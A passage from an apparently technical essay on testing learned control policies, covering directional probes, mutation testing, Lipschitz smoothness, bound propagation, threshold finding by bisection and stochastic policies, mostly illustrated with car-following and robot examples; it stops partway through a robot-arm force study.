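A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should affect the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more favourable, and shortening the gap to the vehicle ahead should not make a car accelerate harder. The tester can apply both this test and the invariance test to any recorded moment, because neither requires a correct answer for the original input.

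Ribeiro and colleagues tried these tests on networks that did well on held-out data. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tested on held-out film-review sentences containing a negation, and BERT was right on 91.5 per cent and RoBERTa on 93.9 per cent. These scores differ by only 2.4 points, but on constructed sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 85 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 7 per cent. When neutral words separated the negation from the praise, BERT failed 74 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 30 per cent. Google's commercial service changed its rating in 21 per cent of cases when only a place name changed, and gave a more favourable rating in 35 per cent of cases when the testers added an insult.

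A two-hour trial with eighteen participants also tested whether the method helps people find faults in a network that detects duplicate questions. Participants without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs each on average, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating many similar sentences found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain came from the list. For a car-following policy, a comparable list might include keeping a distance, stopping, setting off from a queue and driving on an empty road.

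Roelofs and colleagues later ran an invariance test on networks that predict the path of a self-driving car. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might affect the car, and the researchers deleted those that nobody had marked. The networks' prediction error changed by 25 to 38 per cent, although the correct path had not changed. The researchers averaged the size of the change in each scene because many errors went down and others went up, so comparing the average error before and after would have hidden much of the effect.

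*RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) turned directional expectations into three rules for car following: acceleration should not rise with the car's own speed, and should not fall as the gap to the car ahead grows or as that car gets faster relative to the follower. The researchers trained networks on recordings of cars with adaptive cruise control, then checked at each moment of a test recording whether a tiny change in an input would break a rule. A plain network broke the gap rule about 60 per cent of the time, while one penalised during training for breaking the rules never did. When each network drove a simulated car, their acceleration errors were almost equal, at 0.209 and 0.204 m/s², so comparing those errors would not have revealed the difference. The data came from only about ten minutes of driving, so 60 per cent may not be typical of such networks.

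Penalising broken rules in training is a reasonable way to improve a policy, but it makes the same rules less useful as a test. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained language networks on CheckList-style tests. The networks' scores on new examples of the same tests rose sharply, but their performance on other kinds of test and on ordinary data sometimes fell. Some networks learned tricks that passed the tests and were useless for anything else. Mixing ordinary data into the training largely prevented these problems. Testers should therefore keep some types of probe out of training, since new examples of a familiar type are too easy.

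### Eight probes for car following

The set below uses all three types. Inputs are in the order gap (m), speed (m/s), closing speed (m/s), and accelerations are in m/s².

| Situation | Inputs | Expected response | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled behind a car | 35.7, 20, 0 | Within 0.2 of zero | Wrong following distance |
| Too close | 20, 20, 0 | At least 0.5 lower than when settled | Weak or no response to the gap |
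| Stopped car ahead | 100, 20, 20 | Between −4 and −2 | No response to stationary vehicles |
| Empty road | 200, 20, 0 | Between 0.3 and 1 | Braking for nothing |
| Empty road at desired speed | 200, 30, 0 | Within 0.2 of zero | Accelerating past the desired speed |
| Standing in a queue | 2, 0, 0 | No higher than 0.05 | Creeping into the car ahead |
| Close leader pulling away | 20, 20, −10 | No lower than for 20, 20, 0 | Braking for a car that is leaving |
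| Distant leader pulling away | 200, 20, −10 | Within 0.1 of that for 200, 20, 0 | Reacting to a car too far away to matter |

The original Intelligent Driver Model passes seven of the eight probes and fails the one in which a close leader pulls away. Hart and colleagues' version corrects that defect and passes all eight. Some of the expected responses depend on the intended driving style. For example, a policy that had correctly learned to drive like the motorist in Naples, who settles at 23 m, would fail the first probe.

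### Testing the probes with planted faults

A policy may pass every probe because it is good or because the probes are weak. Software engineers check their tests by mutation testing, in which they put deliberate faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. We can check the probes the same way, starting from Hart and colleagues' version of the formula.

The stopped-car probe and both probes with a leader pulling away fail if the sign of the closing speed is reversed, an easy mistake because two conventions are in use. Adding g's extra braking beyond 60 m makes both empty-road probes fail. But all eight probes pass if we plant the fault that makes the car coast when it is close and closing fast, because none of them combines a short gap with a high closing speed. We therefore add a ninth probe, with inputs 20, 20, 10, which requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², the least that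 would avoid a collision if the leader holds its speed.

An engineer can also plant faults in the network itself, either by altering it after training or by putting a fault into the training code or data and training again (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025). Retraining takes a lot of computation, but the resulting faults are better at separating strong test sets from weak ones. To keep planted faults realistic, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) bases them on real reinforcement learning faults collected from public code repositories.

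Counting the parts of a system that the tests exercise does not show how many faults the tests would detect. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) studied systems made of several cooperating AI programs and found that tests could exercise most of a system's parts and still detect few planted faults. The car-following set includes both low and high values of every input, yet it missed the coasting fault.

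A set of probes can be very thorough when the rules are exact. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator, written by ordinary programming rather than learned, that decides whether a software agent may operate a smart-home device. To unlock the front door, it requires seven conditions, including a sensor reading less than 30 seconds old that shows the resident is present. For each condition, they chose a few acceptable values and several unacceptable ones, such as a missing entry, a reading exactly 30 seconds old and one dated in the future. Combining these values gave 378,000 states, which covered all 127 possible combinations of broken conditions. The evaluator accepted exactly the 54 states in which every condition held, and correctly listed the broken conditions in all the others.

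They then ran their tests on eight deliberately faulty evaluators to see whether the tests would catch the faults. For example, one evaluator accepted a reading exactly 30 seconds old, and another ignored the ban on unlocking when the house was in vacation mode. Each of the eight failed at least one check in the full collection, which included the grid, random states, and messages with false claims of permission.

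A grid like this works because the evaluator applies exact rules, so a few well-chosen values can stand for many others. That assumption is much less safe with a learned system. The same researchers gave the seven conditions in plain English to language models in six configurations and had them control the lock. Across all six, the models unlocked the door for 14 per cent of requests whose offending value clearly differed from an acceptable one, but for 69 per cent when only its capitalisation was wrong. When the presence reading was one or two seconds too old, two configurations unlocked every time and the other four never did. Testing one unacceptable value per condition would have missed much of this, so a probe set for a learned policy needs several, including some just past the limit.

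## Smoothness, and what can happen between two probes

However closely a tester spaces the probes, some inputs between them remain untested. A car-following policy that brakes slightly at a gap of 30 m and accelerates slightly at 40 m could still brake hard at 35 m. Whether it can depends on how quickly its action changes with the gap.

### Slope and the Lipschitz constant

The slope between two neighbouring probes is the change in the action divided by the change in the input. In the gap sweep at 20 m/s, the Intelligent Driver Model's acceleration rises from −9.4 m/s² at 10 m to −1.8 m/s² at 20 m, a slope of 0.77 m/s² per metre. Between 30 and 40 m it rises from −0.34 to +0.16 m/s², a slope of 0.05 m/s² per metre.

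The Lipschitz constant L of a policy over a region is the largest such ratio between any two inputs in the region, including inputs that nobody has tested:

`|policy(x) − policy(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|`

For the formula at this speed, L is 2.05 m/s² per metre over gaps from 10 to 200 m, but only 0.26 over gaps from 20 to 200 m, so a value of L means little without its region. The steepest slope in the sweep, 0.77, is well below 2.05 because the formula is steepest at 10 m and flattens over the next ten metres. A slope between probes can never exceed L, so a sweep gives only a lower bound on L. With several inputs, L also depends on how the tester combines them into one distance, for example by counting 1 m/s of speed as equal to 2 m of gap.

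### Smoothness over time

Passengers notice how the acceleration changes from one moment to the next, and this depends on more than the policy's slope. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes by treating each sensor reading as the true state plus noise:

`rate of change of action = slope · (rate of change of state + rate of change of noise)`

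If the slope is 0.05 m/s² per metre and the gap is shrinking at 2 m/s, the acceleration changes by 0.1 m/s² each second. If noise also shifts the gap reading by 0.5 m within a tenth of a second, the reading moves at 5 m/s, and the noise alone changes the acceleration at 0.25 m/s² per second. A gentle policy with a poor sensor can therefore give a rougher ride than a steeper policy with a good one. The plant, the machine that the policy controls, also determines how fast the state changes, and a delay in its response can make even a gentle policy oscillate.

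A sweep of static probes measures only the slope. To measure smoothness over time, the tester needs a recording of the actions. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, split such a recording into its frequencies and average their strengths, giving more weight to higher frequencies. A high score means the commands change rapidly, but the tester cannot tell from it whether the policy or the sensor is responsible.

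### How training affects the slope

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not favour policies whose actions change gradually with the input. Mysore and colleagues show this with a task that has one input, the distance to a target, and one action, which moves the system by exactly the amount chosen. The best action equals the input, so plotting a perfect policy's action against the input would give a straight line. The trained policies instead learned something close to a step function. They pushed fully one way or the other and oscillated around the target.

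Their remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two penalties during training, one for the difference between the actions in consecutive states and one for the difference between the action in a state and the action in a randomly chosen nearby state. With CAPS, the policy for the simple task came much closer to the straight line. On a real quadcopter, power consumption fell by almost 80 per cent compared with an earlier learned controller. The penalties can also make a policy sluggish. On a simulated pendulum, three of the four training algorithms earned less reward with them than without.

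Newer work by Ahn and colleagues tries to reduce this drawback. They drop the penalty on nearby states because it flattens the policy in every direction, including those in which the action should change. They keep the penalty on consecutive states and raise its weight steadily from zero, so the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Across five simulated tasks and two training algorithms, this lowered the roughness score by 63 per cent on average. Of the six smoothing methods compared on the three walking tasks, only theirs never lowered the average reward.

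Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, point out that L is a maximum, but earlier penalties were averages over many training states, so a few very steep places hardly counted. Their penalty gives priority to the steepest places. On a real four-legged robot, it reduced joint speeds and energy use, and the robot stayed upright under abrupt sideways commands that made it fall with the ordinary policy. In a simulated running task, however, stronger smoothing made the robot slower.

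All these penalties act on states at or near those that the policy meets in training. Car-following sweeps often go beyond those states, for example by increasing the gap to 200 m, so a policy trained with a smoothness penalty still needs to be tested with a sweep.

The network's design also affects the shape of the curve. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x), a function with a corner at zero. Softplus units compute log(1 + eˣ), which has almost the same shape but with the corner rounded off. Tailor and Izzo (2019), in *Learning the Optimal State-Feedback via Supervised Imitation Learning*, trained networks of both types to copy optimal flights of a simulated quadcopter. When they varied one coordinate of its position and fixed everything else, the ReLU network's commands had sharp bends and the softplus network's followed a smooth curve. Held-out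 error barely reflected this difference. With three layers of 200 units, for example, it was 0.0064 for ReLU and 0.0066 for softplus. A softplus network can still be just as steep as a ReLU one, because softplus only rounds the corners.

### What a sweep misses and what a Lipschitz bound adds

Suppose a policy matches the formula except that it brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap is between 71 and 73 m. A sweep in steps of 5 m that starts from zero includes 70 and 75 m, so it misses the fault every time. If the tester starts the sweep at a random point, the chance of hitting a fault of width w with steps of size h is

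`chance of a hit = w / h   (or 1, if w is larger than h)`

A sweep with 5 m steps and a random start has a 2/5, or 40 per cent, chance of hitting a fault 2 m wide. A second sweep with its own random start raises the chance to 64 per cent, but the same total number of probes spaced evenly 2.5 m apart would raise it to 80 per cent. Steps of 2 m always hit the fault. Narrow faults are much harder to find when they depend on more inputs. If the same fault occurs only when the speed and the closing speed are each within a particular 1 m/s band, a grid with steps of 5 m and 5 m/s has a chance of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.6 per cent, of hitting it.

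A known Lipschitz constant limits what can happen between probes. Take two probes a distance h apart, with actions u₁ and u₂, and an untested input at distance d from the first. Its action can be at most u₁ + L·d, because it cannot climb faster than L from the first probe. It can also be at most u₂ + L·(h − d), by the same reasoning from the other side. Averaging the two limits removes d:

`action between the probes ≤ (u₁ + u₂)/2 + L·h/2`

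The same argument gives a lower limit of the mean minus L·h/2. At gaps of 70 and 75 m, the formula's acceleration is about 0.6 m/s². If we knew that L was 0.26 over this region, L·h/2 would be about 0.64, and the acceleration between the probes could not fall below about −0.04 m/s², which would rule out braking at 3 m/s².

L is hard to determine. A tester who estimated it from the sweep would find a slope of about 0.005 between 70 and 75 m and would wrongly rule out the fault. A trustworthy maximum has to come from the network's weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, a ReLU never stretches it, and multiplying the factors gives a valid L. The result is usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as it can. Computing the exact value is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

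### When a jump is correct

Sometimes a good policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. A heater with only two settings, for example, must switch abruptly at some temperature. To reach its target in the least time, Tailor and Izzo's quadcopter must use either full thrust or none. The best networks' held-out error on this task was almost three times as large as on a similar task with smooth thrust, partly because a continuous network can approximate a jump only by using a very steep slope.

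Steering around an obstacle can also require a jump in the policy. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. Each car should pass on the side where it starts. Under a continuous policy, moving the starting point slightly moves the whole path slightly. As the starting point shifts from left to right, the path must therefore move across the obstacle, so a car from some starting point hits it. A continuous policy can avoid this by always passing on the same side, though some cars must then take a detour. Even that fails if the starting points surround the obstacle and every car must reach the same goal.

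In simulation, standard algorithms with continuous policies appeared safe when the researchers tested them from random starting points, but they failed in a band less than a centimetre wide around the centre. If the band is 1 cm wide and the starting points cover a 3.5 m lane, a random start falls in it about 0.3 per cent of the time. A tester who notices the symmetry can find the failure with one probe that starts the car exactly in the centre. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small wheeled robot moving at 0.3 m/s. The robot hit the obstacle from the centre under the continuous policy, but avoided it from every starting position under a policy that could jump from left to right.

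A rule against abrupt changes in action would therefore reject the better policy. For the centred car, the test should accept a clear turn to the left or right and count anything in between as a failure. The tester can still require smoothness elsewhere and search for the exact switch point separately.

### The average of two good actions

Behaviour cloning can cause the same crash even without a change in the starting point. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered 0.2 radians to the left around the obstacle and half steered 0.2 radians to the right. Training by least squares looks for the steering angle u that minimises

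`½ · (u − 0.2)² + ½ · (u + 0.2)²`

The mean squared error is lowest, at 0.04, when u = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. A policy that always turned left would avoid the obstacle but have an error of 0.08, because it would be wrong by 0.4 radians on half the examples. On held-out data from the same drivers, the policy that crashes therefore has half the error of the one that always turns left.

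Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found this on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. The network trained by least squares followed an invalid average of the routes and failed every time. It also never succeeded on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another network learned only one of the two grasps and succeeded 85 per cent of the time, so a policy can succeed by committing to one choice in the data without reproducing the others.

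It is less clear how often this problem arises in practice. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct choices per situation in five common robot simulation benchmarks and got averages between 1.0 and 1.2. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared least-squares policies with policies that generate a range of possible actions. With the same network design, the two did about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block that it could go around on either side. Even from a symmetrical position, the generated actions all went to one side, and replacing them with their average lowered the success rate only from 97 to 95 per cent. Averaging is therefore worth probing where experts made different choices in the same situation, but it is unlikely to explain every failure of a cloned policy.

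### Bound propagation

A better way to cover the inputs between probes is to calculate with a whole range of inputs at once. Bound propagation does this by pushing the range through the network layer by layer. Take a toy network whose input x is the density of fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for full fog, and whose output y is a steering error:

`h1 = max(0, x)     h2 = max(0, x − 0.5)     y = h1 − 2·h2`

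Probes at x = 0 and x = 1 both give y = 0, but the error at x = 0.5 is 0.5. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) gives the rules for the simplest form of bound propagation, which uses intervals. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Applying max(0, ·) to an interval means applying it to both ends.

1. The input x lies between 0 and 1.
2. So h1 lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h2 lies between 0 and 0.5.
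3. So −2·h2 lies between −1 and 0, and adding h1 puts y between −1 and 1.

The true range of y is 0 to 0.5. The calculated range is certain to contain it but is much too wide, because the interval calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent when both depend on the same x. A value of −1 would require clear air for h1 and full fog for h2 at the same time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this loss of precision as a trade-off for the method's speed.

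One improvement is to cut the input range into pieces, bound each one and combine the results. With 16 equal pieces, the range for y shrinks to between −0.06 and 0.56. Another is to bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, as in CROWN, the method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). In the toy network, h2 never rises above the line 0.5·x. Because this bound depends on x, the x terms cancel when we calculate that y is at least x − 2 · 0.5·x = 0, which is the exact lower limit. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, whereas an exact method could take hours for a network of 300.

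### Fog and low sun between the test cases

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied CROWN to small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They then took pairs of images from the same camera position, one clear and one in, say, full fog, and blended them:

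`image(s) = clear image + s · (fog image − clear image),   s from 0 to 1`

The strength s replaces thousands of pixels with one unknown number. At each camera position (133 on the arterial road), Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They averaged this over the route and divided by a tolerance of 0.84 degrees. A steering error of that size, held for 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour, would carry the car across the 0.67 m between it and the edge of its lane.

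On the highway, no uniform intermediate strength was worse than full strength, so driving at full strength would have found any failure that a uniform strength could cause. On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions had a larger steering bias at some intermediate strengths than at full strength. In fog, the bias was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. A tester who calculated the bias only at full strength would have passed the network in both conditions.

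In simulated driving, this network left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. The intermediate strengths cannot be the direct cause, although Ghalan and colleagues say they explain the failures, because those laps took place at full strength throughout and the network never received an image at strength 0.41 or 0.60. Judging by the full-strength biases of 0.69 and 0.37, the network should have stayed in its lane.

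Other explanations fit better. Averaging over the route lets a leftward error in one bend cancel a rightward error in another, although either could take the car out of its lane. The tolerance also applies only if the car starts with the full 0.67 m to spare, but under this network it had already drifted by up to 0.42 m in clear conditions. Once the car begins to drift, the network receives views of the road from positions that the calculation may not have included.

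The intermediate strengths may still be dangerous in their own right, but nobody has driven at those strengths. The fog result is marginal. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds to fit their highway laps, and using 1.84 seconds instead would bring 1.01 back within the tolerance. The low-sun result is much less sensitive to this choice, since the time would have to drop to about 1.35 seconds to bring it within the tolerance.

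A blended image may also differ from a real one. A distant tree that full fog hides completely keeps 59 per cent of its contrast in a blend of strength 0.41, but thinner real fog might still hide it. Such differences can matter to a network. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned a mathematical model of fog that looked much like the simulator's because the network reacted far more strongly to it. Driving the same road in thinner simulated fog would show whether the differences matter here.

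Failing the bound doesn't prove that a network drives badly, either. The arterial network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, and its bias stayed within the tolerance at every fixed strength. It failed because the calculation allows the strength to differ at every camera position, and some combinations pushed the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance. To produce those combinations, fog would have to thicken and thin along the road in a particular pattern.

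The calculation covers every strength at each camera position but nothing between the positions. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) also covered the space between positions, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network to generate the runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for details such as the visibility of the centre line. They then joined the two networks into a single function from these four numbers to a steering command, so they could bound the command over whole ranges of positions and headings. They combined those bounds with the aircraft's equations of motion to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so they also measured how far each real training image was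 from the closest generated one.

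## Thresholds: where the controller changes its action

A threshold is an input value at which a policy changes from one kind of action to another, such as from braking to accelerating. The tester often needs to know where this change happens, whether it is abrupt or gradual. For example, at 20 m/s behind a car of equal speed, the Intelligent Driver Model brakes if the gap is smaller than 35.7 m and accelerates if it is larger.

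### Location, sharpness and dependence on other inputs

Two policies can have the same threshold and behave differently around it. The formula's acceleration rises gradually from −0.5 to +0.5 m/s² as the gap grows from 28 to 58 m. Another policy might brake at 3 m/s² whenever the gap is under 35.7 m and coast otherwise. Near the threshold, a sensor error of half a metre changes the formula's acceleration by about 0.02 m/s², but it can make the other policy brake at 3 m/s² when it should coast.

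A threshold's location usually depends on the other inputs. At equal speeds, the formula's threshold is the equilibrium gap. At other closing speeds, the full wanted gap `s*` replaces s0 + v·T in the same equation. If the closing speed rises from 0 to 5 m/s, the threshold moves from 17 to 35 m at a speed of 10 m/s, from 36 to 75 m at 20 m/s, and from 55 to 116 m at 25 m/s. With three inputs, the threshold is therefore a surface, and a sweep along one line finds only the point where that line crosses it. Some thresholds also depend on the policy's earlier inputs.

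Thresholds can also affect each other. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller for J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller starts to steer when the car reaches a set reverse speed, and counter-steers when the car's heading has changed by a set angle. They varied both thresholds in simulation. When steering began at 10 m/s, the car made an acceptable turn in 37.5 to 56.2 per cent of trials, and did better when it counter-steered later. When steering began at 6 m/s, the car succeeded only with the earliest counter-steer, at 75 degrees. A tester who varied the heading threshold at only one of these speeds would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other speed.

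### Saturation

A response saturates when the action reaches its limit and stops changing. At 20 m/s, with braking capped at 9 m/s², the formula saturates for gaps under about 10 m. The plot is flat over this range, as it would be if the policy didn't use the gap. To distinguish the two cases, the tester can plot the uncapped output, or change another input until the action is no longer at its limit and then repeat the sweep.

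The reward used in training influences which kind of response a policy learns. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with the theory of optimal control. In a simple setting, where the action a lies between −1 and 1 and has a proportional effect on the machine's motion, the best action at each moment maximises

`k·a − cost(a)`

Here k measures how much pushing in the positive direction would improve the future reward. The form of the cost determines the shape of the response:

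| Cost of the action | Best action | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 if k is negative, +1 if k is positive | One switch |
| Equal to the size of a | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise −1 or +1 | Two switches, with no action between them |
| Equal to a² | k/2, limited to between −1 and 1 | Gradual, then saturated |

Seyde and colleagues found that trained controllers often used mainly the extreme actions, even though they could choose any value in between. Controllers restricted to the two extremes did about as well on most of the simulated tasks. The training method, as well as the reward, affects how often a controller uses extreme actions. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in the same maze task with a simulated humanoid, under 1 per cent of commands came within 5 per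 cent of their limit with one training method, compared with 92 per cent with another.

For a policy that works mostly at its limits, the timing of each switch matters most. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), a standard learned controller already gave commands of up to 97 per cent of the limit on a task that required full thrust in one direction and then the other. Pushing commands closer to the limit lowered the reward in a simplified version of the problem because it made switching harder.

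### Probing around an intended value

When the tester knows where a threshold should be, a few probes around that value are enough. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) describes two ways to choose them for ordinary software. One tests the last value on one side of the boundary and the first value on the other. The stricter version also tests the next value further in on each side. If a programmer writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10", the program gives the right answers at 10 and 11, so only the stricter version, which also tests 9, exposes the mistake.

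A learned policy needs probes spaced more widely around the threshold. If the policy should brake hard when the gap is 15 m or less, training will probably put the threshold near 15 m but not exactly there. A policy that switches at 15.3 m would fail a probe at 15.1 m because it brakes hard there, although the difference is harmless. If an error of 1 m is acceptable, the tester can require hard braking at 14 m and no hard braking at 16 m. A probe at 15 m only shows on which side of the intended value the threshold lies.

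Probes need to be even further apart when the response changes gradually. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1 per cent of a trade, with a minimum of €1. The rule changes at €100, but at €100.01 both parts of the rule give €1.00 after rounding, so a test there cannot show which part the program used. They move the tests to €99.49 and €100.50, where the two parts give different fees. Similarly, the car-following formula gives accelerations within 0.01 m/s² of zero at gaps of 35.6 and 35.8 m. At 30 and 45 m it gives −0.34 and +0.30 m/s², so probes at those gaps can clearly show that the policy changes from braking to accelerating.

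### Bisection

When nobody has specified where the threshold should be, the tester can find it by bisection. This starts from two inputs that produce different kinds of action. The tester probes halfway between them, keeps the half in which the action changes, and repeats. For the formula at 20 m/s, we can start with gaps of 5 and 105 m. It accelerates at 55 m, so the threshold is between 5 and 55 m. It brakes at 30 m, which leaves 30 to 55 m. Each probe halves the range:

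`remaining range = starting range / 2^n   after n probes`

Ten probes narrow a 100 m range to about 0.1 m (100/1,024), and here they place the threshold between 35.66 and 35.76 m. A sweep with the same precision would take about 1,000 probes. A tester with only one starting input can use a method from *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), which takes larger and larger steps away from that input until the output changes enough, then narrows down the boundary by binary search.

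Bisection finds every threshold only if the action changes once in the range. If the two ends produce different actions, the action changes an odd number of times between them, which may be three or five. For example, the faulty policy matches the formula except that it brakes at gaps of 71 to 73 m. It accelerates at the first probe, 55 m, so the tester discards everything above 55 m, including the fault. The search still ends at 35.7 m, and the result does not reveal the fault. If the two ends produce the same action, bisection cannot start, even though the action may change twice between them.

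A coarse sweep before bisection checks whether the action changes more than once. Probing from 5 to 105 m in steps of 5 m takes 21 probes. If the action changes in only one step, bisecting that step with six more probes locates the threshold to within 0.1 m. If it changes in three steps, the tester bisects each of them. The sweep misses two changes within a single step because the action is the same at both ends, so the steps should be no wider than the narrowest fault that matters, which is 2 m for the faulty policy.

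Chandra Shekar and colleagues used bisection as part of a search over 1,152 combinations of thresholds and driving conditions. They had already run every combination, so they could check what the search missed. After 631 trials, it had found 181 of the 195 acceptable combinations. The other 14 were in two small groups surrounded by failures. The search had sampled 68 combinations from the same two threshold settings, and all of them had failed.

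### Policies that change back

Several studies have found learned policies that change their behaviour more than once, or in the wrong direction. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside in a simulator and moved them further into the lane from one test to the next. A driving network called TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. It began refusing at positions where nothing was in its lane, yet it passed cleanly every time when the objects were furthest into the lane. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that most of the eight autopilots it tested lacked the consistency that many test methods assume, including that a system that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones.

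Success can also peak in the middle of a range. In *SWEEP-Bench* (2026), 12 robot policies did best when a belt moved at intermediate speeds. A tester may therefore find two speeds at which such a policy's success rate falls to a chosen level, one on each side of the peak.

The same problem arises in tests of human perception. Some people see depth best when the images in their two eyes differ by a moderate amount. A common procedure increases the difference after wrong answers and reduces it after right ones, so once the difference is too large, wrong answers push it further from the threshold. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of such people. Methods that assumed performance improves steadily as the difference grows had median errors of more than 4,000 per cent. When the same methods allowed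 for a peak, the median errors were below 5 per cent.

### Policies that act at random

If a policy chooses its actions at random, a single probe cannot show which side of a threshold it is on. The tester instead estimates the probability of each action at every step of a sweep. A common model for two actions, used in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is the logistic curve:

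`probability of braking = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))`

The threshold is the input x = −b/w, where the probability is one half. The probability moves between 25 and 75 per cent over a distance of about 2.2/|w|, so a larger |w| gives a sharper change. For a policy with w = −0.5 per metre of gap and b = 10, the threshold is 20 m and the probability of braking falls from 75 to 25 per cent over 4.4 m. This probability is 92 per cent at 15 m and 8 per cent at 25 m.

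Many networks output these probabilities directly, so the tester can read them without repeating the probe. Otherwise, estimating a probability near one half to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 96 repeats. Ordinary bisection is risky here because one unlucky response can cause the search to discard the half that contains the threshold. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) describes a safer method that assigns a probability to every possible location of the threshold and, after each response, raises the probabilities on the side that response indicates. The method still assumes a single crossing.

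A policy can have a sharp curve without having learned the task well. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simple cooking game to deliver soup to one counter after a short time in the oven and to another after a long time. They then tested the policies on times in between. Networks with enough memory changed gradually from one counter to the other. Networks without memory changed abruptly, but only 8 per cent of them learned to tell the two training times apart.

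Training specified the right counter only for the short and long times, so each network's threshold depended on how it generalized to the times in between. The thresholds of the networks with memory stayed fairly close to the geometric mean of the two times, while people's thresholds stay closer to the ordinary average. For times of 3 and 24 steps, the geometric mean is 8.5 steps and the ordinary average is 13.5.

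Response probabilities are also useful when the randomness comes from the simulator. Bulat and colleagues had cars drive between two parked vehicles at 12 spacings, with three runs at each. The network TFv6 attempted the gap more than half the time when it was wider than 2.82 m (95 per cent interval 2.59 to 3.06 m). It got through without contact more than half the time above 2.84 m, so it rarely attempted a gap it could not clear. Another network, SimLingo, attempted every gap, even when the parked cars closed the road, but got through without contact only from 3.38 m. Its attempts had no threshold in the tested range, and Bulat and colleagues report such a curve as flat.

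### A robot that must stop under force

A policy may respond to the right input but too weakly. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), a driving policy slowed by about 2 m/s when another car stopped in its path, but it hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision. The tester therefore needs to measure the size of a response as well as its direction.

*How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, November 2026), a separate paper from the drone study, did this for a robot arm. The arm lowers a suction cup onto a stack of cases holding battery cells, which tolerate at most 15 N of contact force. It must stop when the cup meets the top case, wait for a vacuum seal, and lift. The robot's camera cannot distinguish stack heights a few millimetres apart, so the arm must rely on its force sensor. The training data were 100 episodes from a scripted expert that pressed on the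 case, backed off by 5 to 10 mm, and lifted once the cup had sealed.

Lee compared four policies trained by behaviour cloning on these episodes. The raw-force policy received the sensor's six force and torque readings along with the images and the arm's position. In the FiLM policy, a fixed formula turned those readings into a few numbers, such as the strength of the contact, which a small added layer used to scale and shift values inside the network. This policy did not receive the raw readings. The remaining two policies were controls. One had the added layer but also received the raw readings, and the other was trained with the force numbers shuffled between examples, so they carried no useful information. On held-out episodes, all four had errors between 0.84 and 0.96 mm per step.

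Lee then took recorded moments when the arm was descending and replaced the force readings with contact readings scaled to 8, 10 and 12 N, leaving everything else unchanged. Lee measured braking as the percentage by which the new readings reduced the policy's original descent command. At 100 per cent the arm would stop, and above that it would retreat.

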